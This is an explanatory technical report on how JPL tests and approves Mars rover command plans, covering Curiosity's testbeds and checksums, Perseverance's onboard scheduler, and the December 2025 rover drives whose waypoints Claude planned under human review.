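| Mission system testbed | The flight software and computer | Battery, heating, mechanisms and instruments | About real time |
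| Vehicle system testbed | The whole rover | Nothing | Real time |

Plansim lets engineers try out a test quickly before running it elsewhere. It can show where the scheduler places activities, but it can't reveal a mismatch between the scheduler and real software such as heater control.

The workstation test set can expose such a mismatch. Testers can pause it, step through it, set temperatures and run several copies at once. Parjan and Gaines reported in 2024 that it ran at six times real time, and Reich and Chien reported eight times in 2025. At the higher speed, simulating a sol takes about three hours. But a workstation can't show whether a calculation will finish in time on the rover's 133-megahertz processor.

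Engineers use the mission system testbed, which has two rover computers but no motors, to test heating that continues while the main computer sleeps and a separate unit controls the heaters. Because the testbed only simulates the heat, it can't show whether a motor would warm up.

Curiosity's vehicle system testbed is a nearly identical rover on Earth that can drive, take images and place its instruments on a rock. However, the gravity, air and soil are different on Mars. The testbed also has no plutonium generator, and the force sensor on its arm is less precise than the one on Mars, according to *Improving Sequence Traceability During Testing and Review for the Mars Science Laboratory* (Denison and Maimone, 2025).

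Most daily plans never reach a testbed. Curiosity's team sorts activities by complexity and risk, and relies on checking and simulation software for ordinary ones, which it can plan and check in a single shift. A new drilling method or software update goes through testbed trials and several reviews, and needs approval before the team adds it to a plan.

### Errors caught on the ground

JPL has published few counts of the errors that simulation catches. Verma and colleagues report that SSim helped to find "tens of fatal bugs" in the flight software, meaning bugs that make the rover stop what it is doing and restart in safe mode. The engineers found these by fuzzing, which here means running large numbers of random command sequences. One of their fuzzing programs tracks which code each sequence reaches so that it can aim later sequences at untested code. The same tests also found faults in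 SSim.

Some of the bugs appeared only when a command had an extreme setting, so ordinary plans might never have triggered them. Fuzzing tests the flight software, and a sequence that runs in SSim without crashing may still do something its writer didn't want.

For the onboard scheduler, Reich and Chien count 59 problem reports from testing and six anomalies in flight up to early 2025. About nine in ten of the known problems were therefore found on the ground, most likely in the workstation test set, where the team did most of its formal testing. There appears to be no published count of faulty daily sequences that simulation caught before uplink.

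### Which files are on board

Simulations of earlier missions assumed that every command sequence was already on the spacecraft. InSight, a stationary JPL lander that studied the interior of Mars, was the first JPL mission to model file uplink as well (Khan, Lever and colleagues, 2021, *Reducing Risk of InSight Surface Operations Through High-Fidelity Command Sequence Modeling*). Its simulation tracked each file from its predicted arrival to its deletion.

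Tracking which command sequences are stored on the lander can expose a mistake that simulating the commands alone would miss. Suppose Monday's plan deletes an old camera sequence and Wednesday's plan calls it. Each plan works if the file is there, but by Wednesday the file is gone. The InSight team could also see which sequences the lander already had and send only the new ones.

That saving depends on recognising a new sequence, which Spirit's team once failed to do. On sol 1237 the planners sent three arm sequences but forgot to mark their names as used. The next day's planners gave the same names to new sequences. To save uplink capacity, the delivery software skipped any sequence whose name was already on board, so Spirit ran the previous day's arm commands again. The repeated commands did no damage, because an error on sol 1237 had left the arm unable to move. Simulating the new sequences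 would not have helped, since the rover never received them.

### Sending the version that passed the test

After the Spirit incident, JPL added a sequence checksum to Curiosity's flight software. The checksum is a short code calculated from all the commands and settings in a sequence. It has about 4.3 billion possible values, so two different sequences are very unlikely to share one. The rover reports the checksum whenever it receives or runs a sequence, so engineers can tell exactly which commands it ran, whatever the file's name.

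A related mistake can happen before uplink. Engineers often correct sequences during a testbed session. If someone then delivers a file saved before the last correction, the rover gets commands that nobody tested. The mistake is easy to overlook in a large activity such as Curiosity's drilling on sol 3512, which used 76 different sequences that issued more than 7,500 commands.

Curiosity's sequence database doesn't prevent this. It stops anyone from changing a delivered sequence without giving it a new version number, but delivery comes after testing. Denison and Maimone rejected the idea of requiring delivery before each test, because it would slow the testing and fill the database with unsafe drafts. They describe a program called SENDIT that compares the two sets of files afterwards:

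1. It finds the names of the activity's sequences in the documents prepared for review.
2. It gets the checksums of the sequences that ran in the testbed from the testbed's telemetry.
3. It takes the delivered sequences from the database, compiles them as if for uplink and calculates their checksums.
4. It lists every sequence in a table and highlights possible problems.

If a tester lengthens a pause from 5 seconds to 10 but delivers the old file, SENDIT highlights the sequence because the checksums differ, even though the names and version numbers match. It also highlights sequences that ran in the test but are neither in the documents nor on the rover, and sequences in the documents that never ran. The last kind is easy to miss when the sequence runs only under a condition that didn't arise in the test.

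Many warnings turn out to be harmless. Engineers have to change some sequences for the testbed because its power supply and force sensor are different. In one test of how to free a stuck drill, they added a command that imitated a fault. Another sequence reduces hammering when the drill cuts quickly. The team could not reliably supply a rock that would trigger this reduction, so reviewers read the commands instead. Someone has to explain each warning in writing, and a reviewer who expects several harmless mismatches could overlook a real error.

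Denison and Maimone say that SENDIT has helped the team find problems much earlier, but they give no count. They note that nobody can tell which of those problems later checks would have missed. One remaining risk is that a sequence altered for the testbed could be sent to the rover. This has not caused a problem on Curiosity, and they suggest keeping a list of all such sequences to prevent it.

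## Perseverance's onboard scheduler

Perseverance's team writes and simulates the rover's command sequences on Earth. Since October 2023, software on the rover has set their start times and scheduled the heating and sleep around them. JPL calls this software the Onboard Planner, but it works as a scheduler because people still pick the activities.

### Why planners padded every activity

Before the change, Perseverance ran on master sequences, as earlier rovers had. Each activity began at a fixed time, so the team had to estimate how long every one would take. An activity that ran over its estimate could cancel the next one and everything that depended on it, and the team then had to work out where the plan had stopped before planning further. According to Gaines and colleagues, planners padded their estimates until this happened in fewer than one plan in a hundred.

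The padding left Curiosity idle between activities. In 2016 Dan Gaines and other JPL researchers reported on several of the rover's science campaigns. According to Parjan and Gaines's summary, activities took 28 percent less time than planned on average, while Gaines and colleagues give the figure as over 20 percent. In each gap the rover waited for the next start time with its computer on, using more power than its generator supplies.

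Long duration estimates also raised the amount of energy a plan was predicted to use. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) gives Curiosity's sol 1170 as an example. The predicted battery charge was too low, so planners dropped a sample-handling activity and shortened the weather measurements.

### Sharing one margin across the sol

Suppose a rover has three activities to run from 11:00 and must be finished by 13:50. The numbers here are invented.

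| Activity | Expected duration | Margin | Slot in a fixed-time plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph rocks | 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 11:00–11:50 |
| Drive | 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 11:50–13:10 |
| Photograph the new site | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 13:10–13:50 |

In the fixed-time plan, each activity can use only its own margin. With an onboard scheduler, each activity starts when the one before it ends, and all three share the 40 minutes of margin. Two different sols show the effect:

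| What happens on Mars | Fixed-time plan | Onboard scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| The activities take 35, 50 and 25 minutes | The rover goes to sleep at 13:50 | The rover goes to sleep at 12:50 |
| The drive takes 90 minutes and the others take as long as expected | The rover stops the drive at 13:10, ten minutes short | Everything is finished by 13:40 |

The team could also make the shared margin smaller. If the three durations vary independently, a long one will often coincide with a short one. If they are also normally distributed, a shared margin of √(10² + 20² + 10²), or about 24 minutes, makes the whole chain as unlikely to overrun as each activity was with its own margin. The saving shrinks if the durations vary together, for example because a cold morning lengthens all the heating.

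When activities share a margin, one slow activity can use up the time left for the others. If the photographs of the new site matter most, the planners can set a 13:20 cutoff for the drive, which always leaves 30 minutes for the photographs.

### The plan file

The team now sends the rover a plan file instead of a master sequence. For each activity, the file lists:

- the command sequence to start, and a cleanup sequence for when the rover has to cut the activity short
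- its priority, expected duration and power use
- its earliest start, latest start and cutoff time
- the mechanisms that must be warm, and the equipment that no other activity may use meanwhile
- the other activities it has to wait for.

Connell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a set of science observations that should take 53 minutes. The old master sequence starts them at 11:54 and runs the cleanup at 13:05, so it sets aside 71 minutes. The plan file lets the rover run them at any time between 11:30 and 13:30 and makes the drive wait until they finish.

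### Placing activities in order of priority

The scheduler builds its timetable one activity at a time:

1. It takes the activity with the highest priority that it has not yet placed.
2. It starts from the permitted times and removes those when the rover would draw too much power, when another activity has the equipment, or when a required activity has not finished.
3. For the times that remain, it checks that there is room to heat the motors and that the battery will stay above its limit, given when the rover will be awake.
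4. It puts the activity at a time that passes and goes on to the next one.

This method is called greedy because the scheduler never goes back to move or delete an activity it has placed. That saves a lot of computing, but it can leave out activities that would have fitted. Suppose an hour-long measurement may start between 12:00 and 15:00. A 20-minute photograph with a lower priority needs the same equipment and must start between 12:00 and 12:30. The scheduler puts the measurement at 12:00 and then has no place for the photograph. Starting the measurement at 12:30 would have left room for both.

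Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024) explain in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview* that JPL tried to reduce the large sources of waste and accepted that some time and energy would go unused. Hazelrig and colleagues teach operators to expect that nine times out of ten an activity will start as early as its window allows, even if a later start would use less energy.

The team can usually correct a bad result before uplink, because Copilot, the scheduler on the ground, uses the same algorithms as the rover. *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) introduced Copilot as a way to produce plans faster after landing. In the example, Copilot would also leave out the photograph, and its companion program Crosscheck would show that the measurement had taken the only time when the photograph was possible. A planner could then raise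 the photograph's priority or give the measurement a later window. But if the shared algorithms contain an error, Copilot will probably make the same mistake as the rover, so agreement between the two does not show that the schedule is right.

### Between one schedule and the next

Calculating a schedule on the rover's 133-megahertz processor, which about 90 flight software tasks share, has taken an average of six seconds in flight. The designers allowed for 30 seconds, with 60 as the limit. If the scheduler set an activity to start immediately, the start time would pass before the calculation finished. The scheduler therefore cannot place any new start within a set period after the current time, called the commit window. A separate program, the plan controller, takes over activities already due in that period.

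The controller is the executive in this system. Once a second, it compares the schedule with the state of the rover, and it can change start times without a new schedule:

- If the rover is idle and the next activity is ready, the controller starts it early.
- If an activity is due but its motors are still cold or the previous activity is still running, the controller delays it.
- If the delay grows too long, the controller gives up on that start time, and the scheduler looks for another.

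JPL calls this flexible execution. It also recovers the time lost to the commit window. If the window were 60 seconds and a calculation took six, for example, the controller could start a waiting activity as soon as the new schedule was ready. The developers had considered predicting how long each calculation would take and adjusting the window to match, but decided the gain did not justify the extra code and testing.

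The scheduler runs only when a new plan arrives, the rover wakes up, an activity ends much earlier or later than scheduled, an activity fails or the controller abandons it, or an hourly timer goes off while the rover is awake. A limit on how often it can run protects the other software. This limit matters most during a drive, because the scheduler has priority over the program that steers the rover around obstacles and could otherwise keep interrupting it.

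### Heating and sleep

Gaines calls heating by far the most complicated part of the scheduler's job. A motor needs more heating in the cold morning than at midday, so how long heating takes depends on when it starts. Two activities that use the same motor can share one period of heating. Only some heaters can run while the main computer sleeps, and at some times of day it is too cold to warm a motor at all. To limit the number of possibilities, the scheduler treats the temperature as constant within ten-minute intervals.

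If the thermal model predicts too little heating, as in the earlier example of the camera motor, a fixed-time plan may break a flight rule. On Perseverance, the controller waits until the motor is warm, so the mistake causes only a delay or a lost observation.

Better heating has also improved some of the data. SHERLOC, a spectrometer on the rover's arm, works best in a narrow range of temperatures, and the old padded heating times often left it too warm. The rover can now start heating later on a warm day and begin measuring as soon as the instrument is ready. But Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, cautions that the range is so narrow that SHERLOC tolerates little of this flexibility in timing.

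The scheduler puts the rover to sleep whenever the rover has nothing to do. Perseverance failed to collect rock samples on sols 942 and 947, and each time the scheduler put the rover to sleep instead of keeping it awake for the rest of the planned work. Moffi and colleagues report that this saved about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40 percent of the battery's charge. The team could therefore try again on the next sol instead of using it to recharge the battery.

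### The padding that remains

The rover can measure its temperatures and battery charge, but the team on Earth still has to predict them to decide how much to put in a plan. This is harder because the mission has three power models, which it had not reconciled by March 2025. Hazelrig and colleagues say that the ground model still includes a lot of idle time. The model predicts that the battery will drop lower than it does, so the team leaves out activities that the rover would have had enough energy for.

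The rover also can't always keep the energy it saves, because a full battery can't store any more. In the first months of use, it had to discard about 20 percent of what it saved.

The mission's main remedy is the optional activity, which the scheduler runs only if there is enough time and energy. The team leaves optional activities out of the ground power prediction, since the rover will skip them if there isn't enough energy. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports an informal analysis of more than 300 sols in which 96 percent of optional activities ran, adding about 7.7 percent to the planned activities. Many are weather observations. In one case the rover filmed for dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time of day for seeing them.

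A rate of 96 percent is good for science, but it also reflects how cautious the predictions still are. If the ground model were accurate and the team planned up to its limit, the rover would often have no energy left for extra activities.

Drives benefit similarly, because a drive that starts early can go further before its cutoff. Gaines reports that the scheduler added nearly 800 metres of driving in its first year, including 75 metres on the best single drive.

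In some plans the team has had to put padding back. If a heated activity can move by less than 15 minutes, a slightly colder morning could push it out of its window, and the rover would drop it. COCPIT, the planning program on the ground, now adds a dummy activity 20 minutes earlier in such cases, so the rover wakes up and starts heating sooner. This makes the rover less likely to drop the activity, but it uses extra energy every time, including on mornings when the prediction was right.

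### Proving that the scheduler finishes

A scheduler that got stuck in a calculation would leave the rover without an up-to-date plan, so JPL analysed the algorithm on paper as well as testing it. Reich and Chien describe an argument that the scheduler always stops because each part of it processes a limited amount of input.

The analysis led JPL to change how the scheduler calculates when to start heating a motor so that it is warm at a given time, such as 12:00. The length of the heating depends on its start time, so the scheduler has to solve an equation. An early version used a root-finding method, which makes repeated guesses and may need many of them or never reach an answer. JPL replaced it with a table that gives the answer in a single step.

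The researchers also estimated how the amount of computing grows. For *n* activities and *p* periods of heating, the largest term in their formula simplifies to

(8 + 128(1 + *p*)<sup>3</sup>) *n*<sup>3</sup>

Doubling the number of activities can therefore multiply the work by almost eight. This is one reason the scheduler considers only some of a plan's activities at a time. A plan can hold up to 100, and as the rover completes activities, the scheduler adds others from the waiting list. JPL had meant to add this feature later, but trials showed that plans covering several sols needed it from the start.

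These results show that the scheduler will finish and roughly how long it will take, but not that its schedules are correct. JPL established correctness by testing.

### Testing abilities one at a time

Earth Observing-1's testers varied a single scenario, which works poorly for a rover that recalculates its schedule about 16 times a sol. Even if each recalculation had only two possible outcomes, there would be 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, versions of one sol.

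Perseverance's testers checked each of the scheduler's abilities separately, such as heating, sleep, handing over from one plan to the next, or working alongside the rover's fault protection. For each one, they set up the conditions that should trigger it, mostly on the workstation test set. They fed the software false temperatures, changed the heating tables, or sent a command that made an activity fail.

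As a second line of testing, the team converted real plans from sols 100 to 600 to the new format. They had also intended to run large numbers of randomly varied plans, but dropped this because they had so many real ones. Reich and Chien say random testing would have been critical if the scheduler had been in use at landing. The real plans provided realistic durations and temperatures, but people had written them for fixed times, so they were weaker evidence of how the scheduler would handle plans that use optional activities or let the rover change the order.

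### One dependency test

Parjan and Gaines describe a test of how activities wait for one another. It uses three conditions. "Completed with success" means what it says, "finished" includes activities that ended in failure, and "finished or not scheduled" also covers an activity for which the scheduler found no place. The test plan had five activities:

| Activity | Condition for starting |
|---|---|
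| A | None |
| B | None |
| C | A completed with success, and B finished |
| D | C finished or not scheduled |
| E | D finished or not scheduled |

1. The scheduler's initial timetable contained all five.
2. While A was running, the tester sent a command that made it end in failure.
3. The scheduler recalculated and dropped C, whose condition could no longer hold.
4. D could still run, because C was now "not scheduled", and E could run after D.

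If D had required C to be "finished", the rover would have lost D as well, and with a chain of such strict conditions it would have lost E too. The looser condition still kept the activities in order, since D could not start while C was waiting to run. The tests used this structure because the rover's drivers intended to build their plans that way.

The right condition depends on the purpose of the activities. Pictures of the rover's surroundings are useful even if the drive before them failed, but drilling should not start unless the arm reached the rock. If a planner chooses "finished" as the condition for drilling, the scheduler can start the drill even when the arm failed to reach the rock. Tests of the scheduler will not reveal this mistake, because the scheduler is working correctly.

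The testers also covered references to activities that don't exist. The scheduler treats any condition on such an activity as false, even if the condition is that the activity is not scheduled. If a planner mistypes a reference, the rover may lose an observation, but it won't run an activity without checking the intended condition.

### Counting the tests

JPL has published two sets of totals for the test campaign:

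| | Parjan and Gaines, 2024 | Reich and Chien, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | The release of October 2023 only | Scope not stated, in a talk about both releases |
| Groups of tests | 32 | 35 |
| Individual test cases | No total | 182 |
| Requirements met | 154 | 139, including design guidance |
| Problems found in testing | 57 | 59 |

The later list has more tests but fewer requirements, so the two lists must count requirements differently, and the difference between their totals does not show what the later release added.

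Not all of the 57 problems in the 2024 total led to software changes; for some, the team adopted a workaround such as a new flight rule. Several of the most serious problems concerned heating, where the scheduler has to work with older flight software and hardware that JPL had not designed for it.

### From trials to daily use

JPL rehearsed with its full-size test rover on Earth in July 2022, November 2022 and August 2023. In the last rehearsal, the team planned one sol, ran it on the rover and used the results to plan the next, as it would in real operations.

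In between, from May to July 2023, it ran three trials on Mars:

1. The scheduler controlled Perseverance for about 30 minutes, using dummy activities that moved nothing. It started some early and some late, and stopped one that ran too long.
2. It managed radio passes, sleep and heating, again with dummy activities.
3. It ran the rover for a whole sol with real science and engineering work.

More than 150 people took a training course that lasted over ten hours. After the scheduler went into regular use on 5 October 2023, a specialist sat in on planning shifts for about six months.

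JPL also limited what the scheduler could do at first. In the initial release, the team added constraints to every plan that kept activities mostly in their original order, so the scheduler could lengthen or shorten the schedule but not rearrange it. These limits let the team see how the scheduler behaved while few unexpected outcomes were possible on each sol. By May 2024, the rover could also reorder activities within limits, extend drives and run optional activities.

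The mission had agreed beforehand to go back to master sequences under certain conditions, including planning shifts that remained too long and almost any odd heating behaviour. Since then, it has used master sequences only in special circumstances, such as software updates, recovery from safe mode and the weeks when the sun blocks communication with Mars.

### The flight record

| Up to | Plans | Sols | Schedules calculated | Activities run |
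|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | 257 | 429 | 6,917 | 7,810 |
| 25 September 2025 | 384 | 656 | 10,688 | 11,864 |
| December 2025 | More than 400 | More than 700 | About 16 a day | More than 12,000 |

The December figures come from a conference abstract in *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026), which also mentions more than 20 kilometres of driving and more than ten rock cores.

By early 2025, 25 problem reports had involved the new way of planning, and six of them concerned failed activities. Waldram assigns three and a half of these to mistakes in the heating tables that the team prepares on Earth, one and a half to the scheduler's code, and one to a ground procedure. The halves presumably belong to one failure with two causes. Gaines counts five reports of flaws in the scheduler's code during its first year, two of which led to a lost activity. In one, the scheduler failed to schedule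 an activity. In the other, the team started a plan in an unusual way, through an orbiter, and the rover rejected the whole file.

Wrong heating data therefore did more harm than bad scheduling. New scripts process the heating tables, but a person must still review the results and can miss an error.

Six failures in 257 plans is about one in 43. That rate can't be compared directly with the old target of one overrun in a hundred plans, because the target covered only overruns and these six failures had other causes. Hazelrig and colleagues also credit the flexible schedules with preventing several minor faults during the Martian winter. No problem was serious enough to make the team stop using the scheduler.

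### Approving a plan whose times will change

A team that approved a master sequence knew when each activity would start, but a plan file can produce a different timetable each time it runs. The mission has given up on simulating every possible timetable and simulates only the most likely before uplink.

Constraints can rule out most of the possible orders for a sol's activities. For example, a hypothetical sol might include morning science, a drive, pictures of the new site, a radio pass and two weather readings. These six activities can run one after another in 720 different orders. If the first four must happen in the order listed, 30 orders remain. If the first weather reading must also come before the drive and the second after it, six remain. These six differ only in when the rover reads the weather.

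The reviewers therefore approve limits on when each activity can run instead of exact times. They can ask whether the drive would be acceptable at its earliest and latest permitted starts, and whether stopping it at its cutoff would cause problems. The scheduler cannot alter the command sequences in each activity, which people have written and checked.

The rest of the protection is on the rover. Gaines explains that the scheduler sits above the same safeguards that protect the rover from human mistakes:

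- It can't change the radio passes, and the flight software refuses any sleep that would interfere with one.
- It starts activities through the same sequencing software that a master sequence would use, so the checks on conflicting activities still apply.
- Fault monitors track power, temperature and battery charge independently, and JPL added more of them to watch for battery and planning errors.

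These safeguards keep Perseverance safe but do not guarantee that it will complete the plan. If the battery is much lower than predicted, the scheduler will drop the afternoon's science. The approval process also does not test whether the scheduler could complete the plan for every possible duration of its activities, as a dynamic controllability check would. Chien notes that with a model of how likely each activity is to run long, the software could warn planners about fragile plans. For now, planners protect an important activity by setting cutoffs on the ones before it.

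Because the approved timetable is only a forecast, the team has to find out afterwards what the rover did. Perseverance sends back a record of each schedule, and a program copies the actual times into a new version of the plan. The team uses this version to predict the battery's state and to start the next simulation. If a result is puzzling, engineers can rerun the scheduling code on Earth from the conditions the rover recorded and follow each step that led the scheduler to drop or move an activity.

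## The Perseverance drives planned by a language model, December 2025

Perseverance's onboard scheduler can move a drive earlier or later, but it doesn't choose the route. Rover drivers at JPL normally plan the route by placing waypoints, fixed points where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. On 8 and 10 December 2025 (sols 1707 and 1709), the rover drove 210 and 246 metres along waypoints chosen by Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls these the first drives on another world planned by artificial intelligence. Rovers had been finding their own way around rocks for years, but these drives were new because a language model, instead of a person, chose the waypoints.

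By then a small JPL team had spent three weeks trying generative AI on a few operations tasks. NASA JPL (2025) mentioned the trial on the day of the second drive and described the software as an aid to the rover's drivers.

### From orbital images to waypoints

JPL's account and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* together give the following process:

1. Engineers collected data and experience from years of driving the rover and gave them to Claude Code, an Anthropic program in which the model can read files and write code.
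2. Claude analysed orbital images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, together with slope data from digital elevation models. It identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples.
3. It joined ten-metre segments into a continuous path with waypoints.
4. It criticised its own path and revised the waypoints.
5. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a text format with labelled fields that JPL originally developed for Spirit and Opportunity.

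Human drivers usually place waypoints up to 100 metres apart, so three could cover the second drive. If each of Claude's segments ended in a waypoint, the same route had about 25. That fixes the route in much more detail, but the detail is only as good as the orbital images. A HiRISE map of a nearby region that JPL sent to the rover the same month has pixels 50 centimetres across, according to Maimone, Verma and colleagues, in *Roving on the Edge*. On such a map a ten-metre segment is 20 pixels long, and a boulder half a metre wide is a single pixel. (HiRISE's sharpest images show about twice as much detail.)

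The model's review of its own work can catch some mistakes, such as a segment drawn through a boulder field that Claude had marked. But if Claude had mistaken a patch of ripples for firm ground, it would probably do so again, because the review used the same images. Remote Agent's testers had a similar problem when they generated a test oracle from the planner's own rules.

### What the digital twin checked

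JPL then ran the drive commands through a virtual copy of the rover, which it calls a digital twin. Anthropic describes this as the simulation the mission uses every day, so Claude's commands went through the same check as a human driver's. The simulator was presumably SSim, which runs the rover's flight software on a simulated vehicle.

NASA JPL says the team verified "over 500,000 telemetry variables" before sending the commands, to ensure the commands were fully compatible with the flight software. The figure most likely counts items in the simulated telemetry, such as the rover's position, tilt or motor currents. It may also include the several hundred thousand settings and state values that engineers copy from the real rover into SSim each planning day. Anthropic says the modelled variables were used to check the rover's projected positions and predict hazards along the route. Neither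 organisation has published a list of the variables.

The figure of 500,000 values is a poor guide to how strict the check was, and the values are not separate hazards or tests. The elevation map doesn't record how well the wheels will grip, so all of them could look normal on a drive into loose sand.

The simulation is much better at finding faults in the commands or routes that would exceed the rover's tilt limit. But for ground that the rover's cameras have not yet covered, the simulator's elevation map also has to come from orbital data. If Claude and the simulator both relied on the same slope data, an error in it could have gone unnoticed.

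### What the drivers changed

The rover's drivers also reviewed the plans, and Anthropic reports that they needed to make only minor changes. In the one example it gives, the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. The drivers had images taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen and which showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did. They divided the route more precisely there than Claude had, presumably by placing waypoints closer together.

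Waypoint spacing matters most where the route is narrow and curved. For example, a corridor between ripples might be 4 metres wide and curve with a radius of 20 metres. Perseverance is about 2.7 metres wide, so it would have 65 centimetres to spare on each side if it stayed in the middle. If it drove straight between waypoints ten metres apart on the centre line, it would stray up to 63 centimetres from that line and almost touch the ripples. With waypoints five metres apart, it would stray up to 16 centimetres.

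Anthropic's example of a correction is hard to reconcile with two statements by NASA JPL. JPL said the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners. That could be true of the orbital data planners use to sketch a long route, but the drivers who reviewed this route had more data. JPL also said the AI created the route without input from human route planners. That could describe the route Claude delivered, but not the edited route sent to Mars. Anthropic's account is probably right on both points, because the company had little reason to invent a correction to its own product's work.

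Neither organisation has published a full list of the changes or estimated what would have happened without them. The known correction depended on ground-level images that the model lacked, so giving it those images might have made the correction unnecessary. The images would probably help less with distant ground, because a rover's cameras show nearby ground best. For the far end of a 246-metre drive, the drivers probably also had to rely mostly on images from orbit.

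### The rover's own hazard avoidance

Between waypoints, Perseverance can steer for itself with its navigation software, AutoNav. How much freedom it has depends on the drive mode that the team commands. Maimone and colleagues give the distance the rover had driven in each mode by sol 1710, the day after the second drive:

| Mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Steers around obstacles it detects and around keep-out zones set by people | 31,857 m | 75% |
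| Guarded | Assesses the terrain in the same way, but stops at an obstacle | 257 m | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | Follows the path sent from Earth | 9,911 m | 23% |

The rover evidently had this freedom on 10 December. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, an animation made from that drive's data, shows a waypoint and the path options the rover was evaluating from moment to moment. These are drawn on a height map that the rover built from its own data during the drive. JPL's drivers use such animations to work out why the rover chose one path over another.

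Claude's waypoints set the general course, and the rover's AutoNav system chose the path between them. If Claude had overlooked a boulder, AutoNav would probably have detected it and steered around it.

AutoNav gives much less protection against sand. *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024) points out that rovers can identify only geometric hazards, those visible in the shape of the ground, while human planners judge the terrain itself. Flat, loose sand is not a geometric hazard. More than a year before Claude's drives, Perseverance's team judged Summerland Trail, a hill on the crater rim, easy to climb because it looked like ground the rovers had crossed before, but the wheels slipped so much that numerous drives stopped early.

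Boulder fields and sand ripples, two of the hazards Claude looked for, carried different risks. Soft soil can trap a rover permanently, as happened to Spirit after it drove into some in 2009. The remaining defences against the ripples were the drivers' review and the slip limit, which stops a drive once the wheels lose too much grip.

JPL engineers are working on this weakness. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes a learned model that gives each pixel of a camera image a hazard rating, which the navigation software then adds to its map. If the rover tries to cross ground rated above a set limit, it stops with an error. In tests on images from earlier sols, the model flagged sand ripples and a dune where the wheels had slipped by 30 percent, and it rated flat bedrock as safe. The engineers also ran the model on a test rover with the same wheels and suspension as Perseverance, but the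 calculation needed a separate graphics processor that the rover on Mars doesn't have.

Waypoints taken from an orbital map also depend on the rover knowing where it is on that map. During a drive, Perseverance measures its progress by comparing successive images, and small errors add up. An error of 1 percent, for example, would put it about 2.5 metres off after 246 metres, enough to miss the invented corridor. Perseverance can now correct its position by matching its images to a stored orbital map, but it first completed the whole procedure on 2 February 2026, eight weeks after the first drive Claude planned.

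### The planned route and the driven one

NASA JPL published an orbital image of the 10 December drive with the AI-planned route in magenta and the actual route in orange, but gave no figure for the distance between them. It is unclear from the caption whether the magenta line includes the drivers' changes. According to Anthropic, the rover successfully drove the planned path.

A gap between the planned and driven routes would not by itself show that Claude planned badly, since AutoNav is supposed to leave the straight line when it finds a better route. To judge the plan, an engineer would have to check which detours avoided obstacles that should have been visible in the orbital images. JPL has the data for this comparison but has not published one.

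The second drive took two and a half hours, an average of 98 metres an hour. The rover averages 93 in its standard autonomous mode, so it seems to have moved at its usual pace. The distances were not exceptional either, as Perseverance had driven 411.7 metres in one sol the previous June.

### What two supervised drives can show

The drives were the first on another planet to follow a route planned by a language model. They showed that a model can produce a route in the format the rover's tools accept, that the route can pass JPL's usual simulation after light editing, and that the rover can then drive it.

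Two successful drives give almost no information about how often routes planned by a language model would fail. A method that failed half the time would still succeed twice in a row one time in four, and one that failed 78 percent of the time would do so about one time in twenty.

The success also came from the whole process, in which Claude proposed the waypoints, the simulator tested the commands, the drivers corrected the route and AutoNav steered between the waypoints. Two successful drives don't show how the unedited routes would have performed, or whether human drivers would have chosen better ones. Neither account names the version of Claude, so an outside group could not repeat the test.

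JPL could learn far more without risking the rover by having a model replan past drives from the information available before each one. It has images and slip measurements from more than 40 kilometres of driving. Engineers could count how many of the model's routes crossed ground where the wheels had slipped badly, and compare that count with the human drivers' record. They would have to leave out any drive whose outcome they had already given the model. Neither JPL nor Anthropic has published Claude's hazard detection rate or a measured time saving, though Anthropic has reported the engineers' estimate of the time saved.

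### Since December 2025

There appears to be no technical paper on the two drives, and no published report of another drive planned this way on any mission. Maimone and colleagues cover the rover's driving up to sol 1720 without mentioning the two drives. When Perseverance broke the distance record for driving on another world in October 2026, NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) described AutoNav as plotting its course between waypoints "selected by rover planners on Earth". JPL may have used Claude again without announcing it, but the method does not seem to have become routine.

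Other researchers have tried putting the model on the vehicle. *OWLS* (2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, helps produce a new path with each camera image. The researchers tested it on a four-wheeled rover on Earth and on simulated versions of Perseverance and India's lunar rover Pragyan. Each planning cycle took about 0.7 seconds on a powerful laptop graphics processor. Drivers on Earth could not review such paths before the rover followed them, so the safeguards would have to be on board.

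In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) use a conventional search program, not a language model, to plan routes for a simulated mission modelled on NASA's lunar rover VIPER. The simulated rover has to visit three drill sites and reach an exit point within 24 hours. The language model answers the science team's questions about the route and can rerun the planner under conditions they choose, but cannot override it. For example, when a user forced a different order of sites, the new plan took 24.45 hours, over the limit.

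When the model had access to the planner and its documents, 90.9 percent of its answers were faithful to the planner's results, compared with 26.7 percent without that access. A second language model graded the answers and agreed with human judges 87.8 percent of the time. The model was reliable when asked for facts or for new runs of the planner. Its explanations of why the planner had chosen a path were inconsistent and sometimes wrong, and a reviewer would need such explanations to decide whether to approve a route.

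## Mars missions where the ground or hardware differed from the plan

Human planners have also sent Mars vehicles into trouble with plans that had passed their checks. In the six cases below, engineers on Earth wrote the plans, and no automatic planner chose the activities. The cases are therefore evidence about the models that people used for planning and checking, and not about automatic planners. (Remote Agent's halt in 1999 was different, because its cause was a software fault.)

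The models were wrong in three ways. Some had the wrong value for a quantity, such as how much the wheels would slip. Some left out a condition, such as a crust over loose soil. Others described the hardware as it was when new, although parts of it had since worn out or broken.

### Opportunity in the Purgatory ripple, 2005

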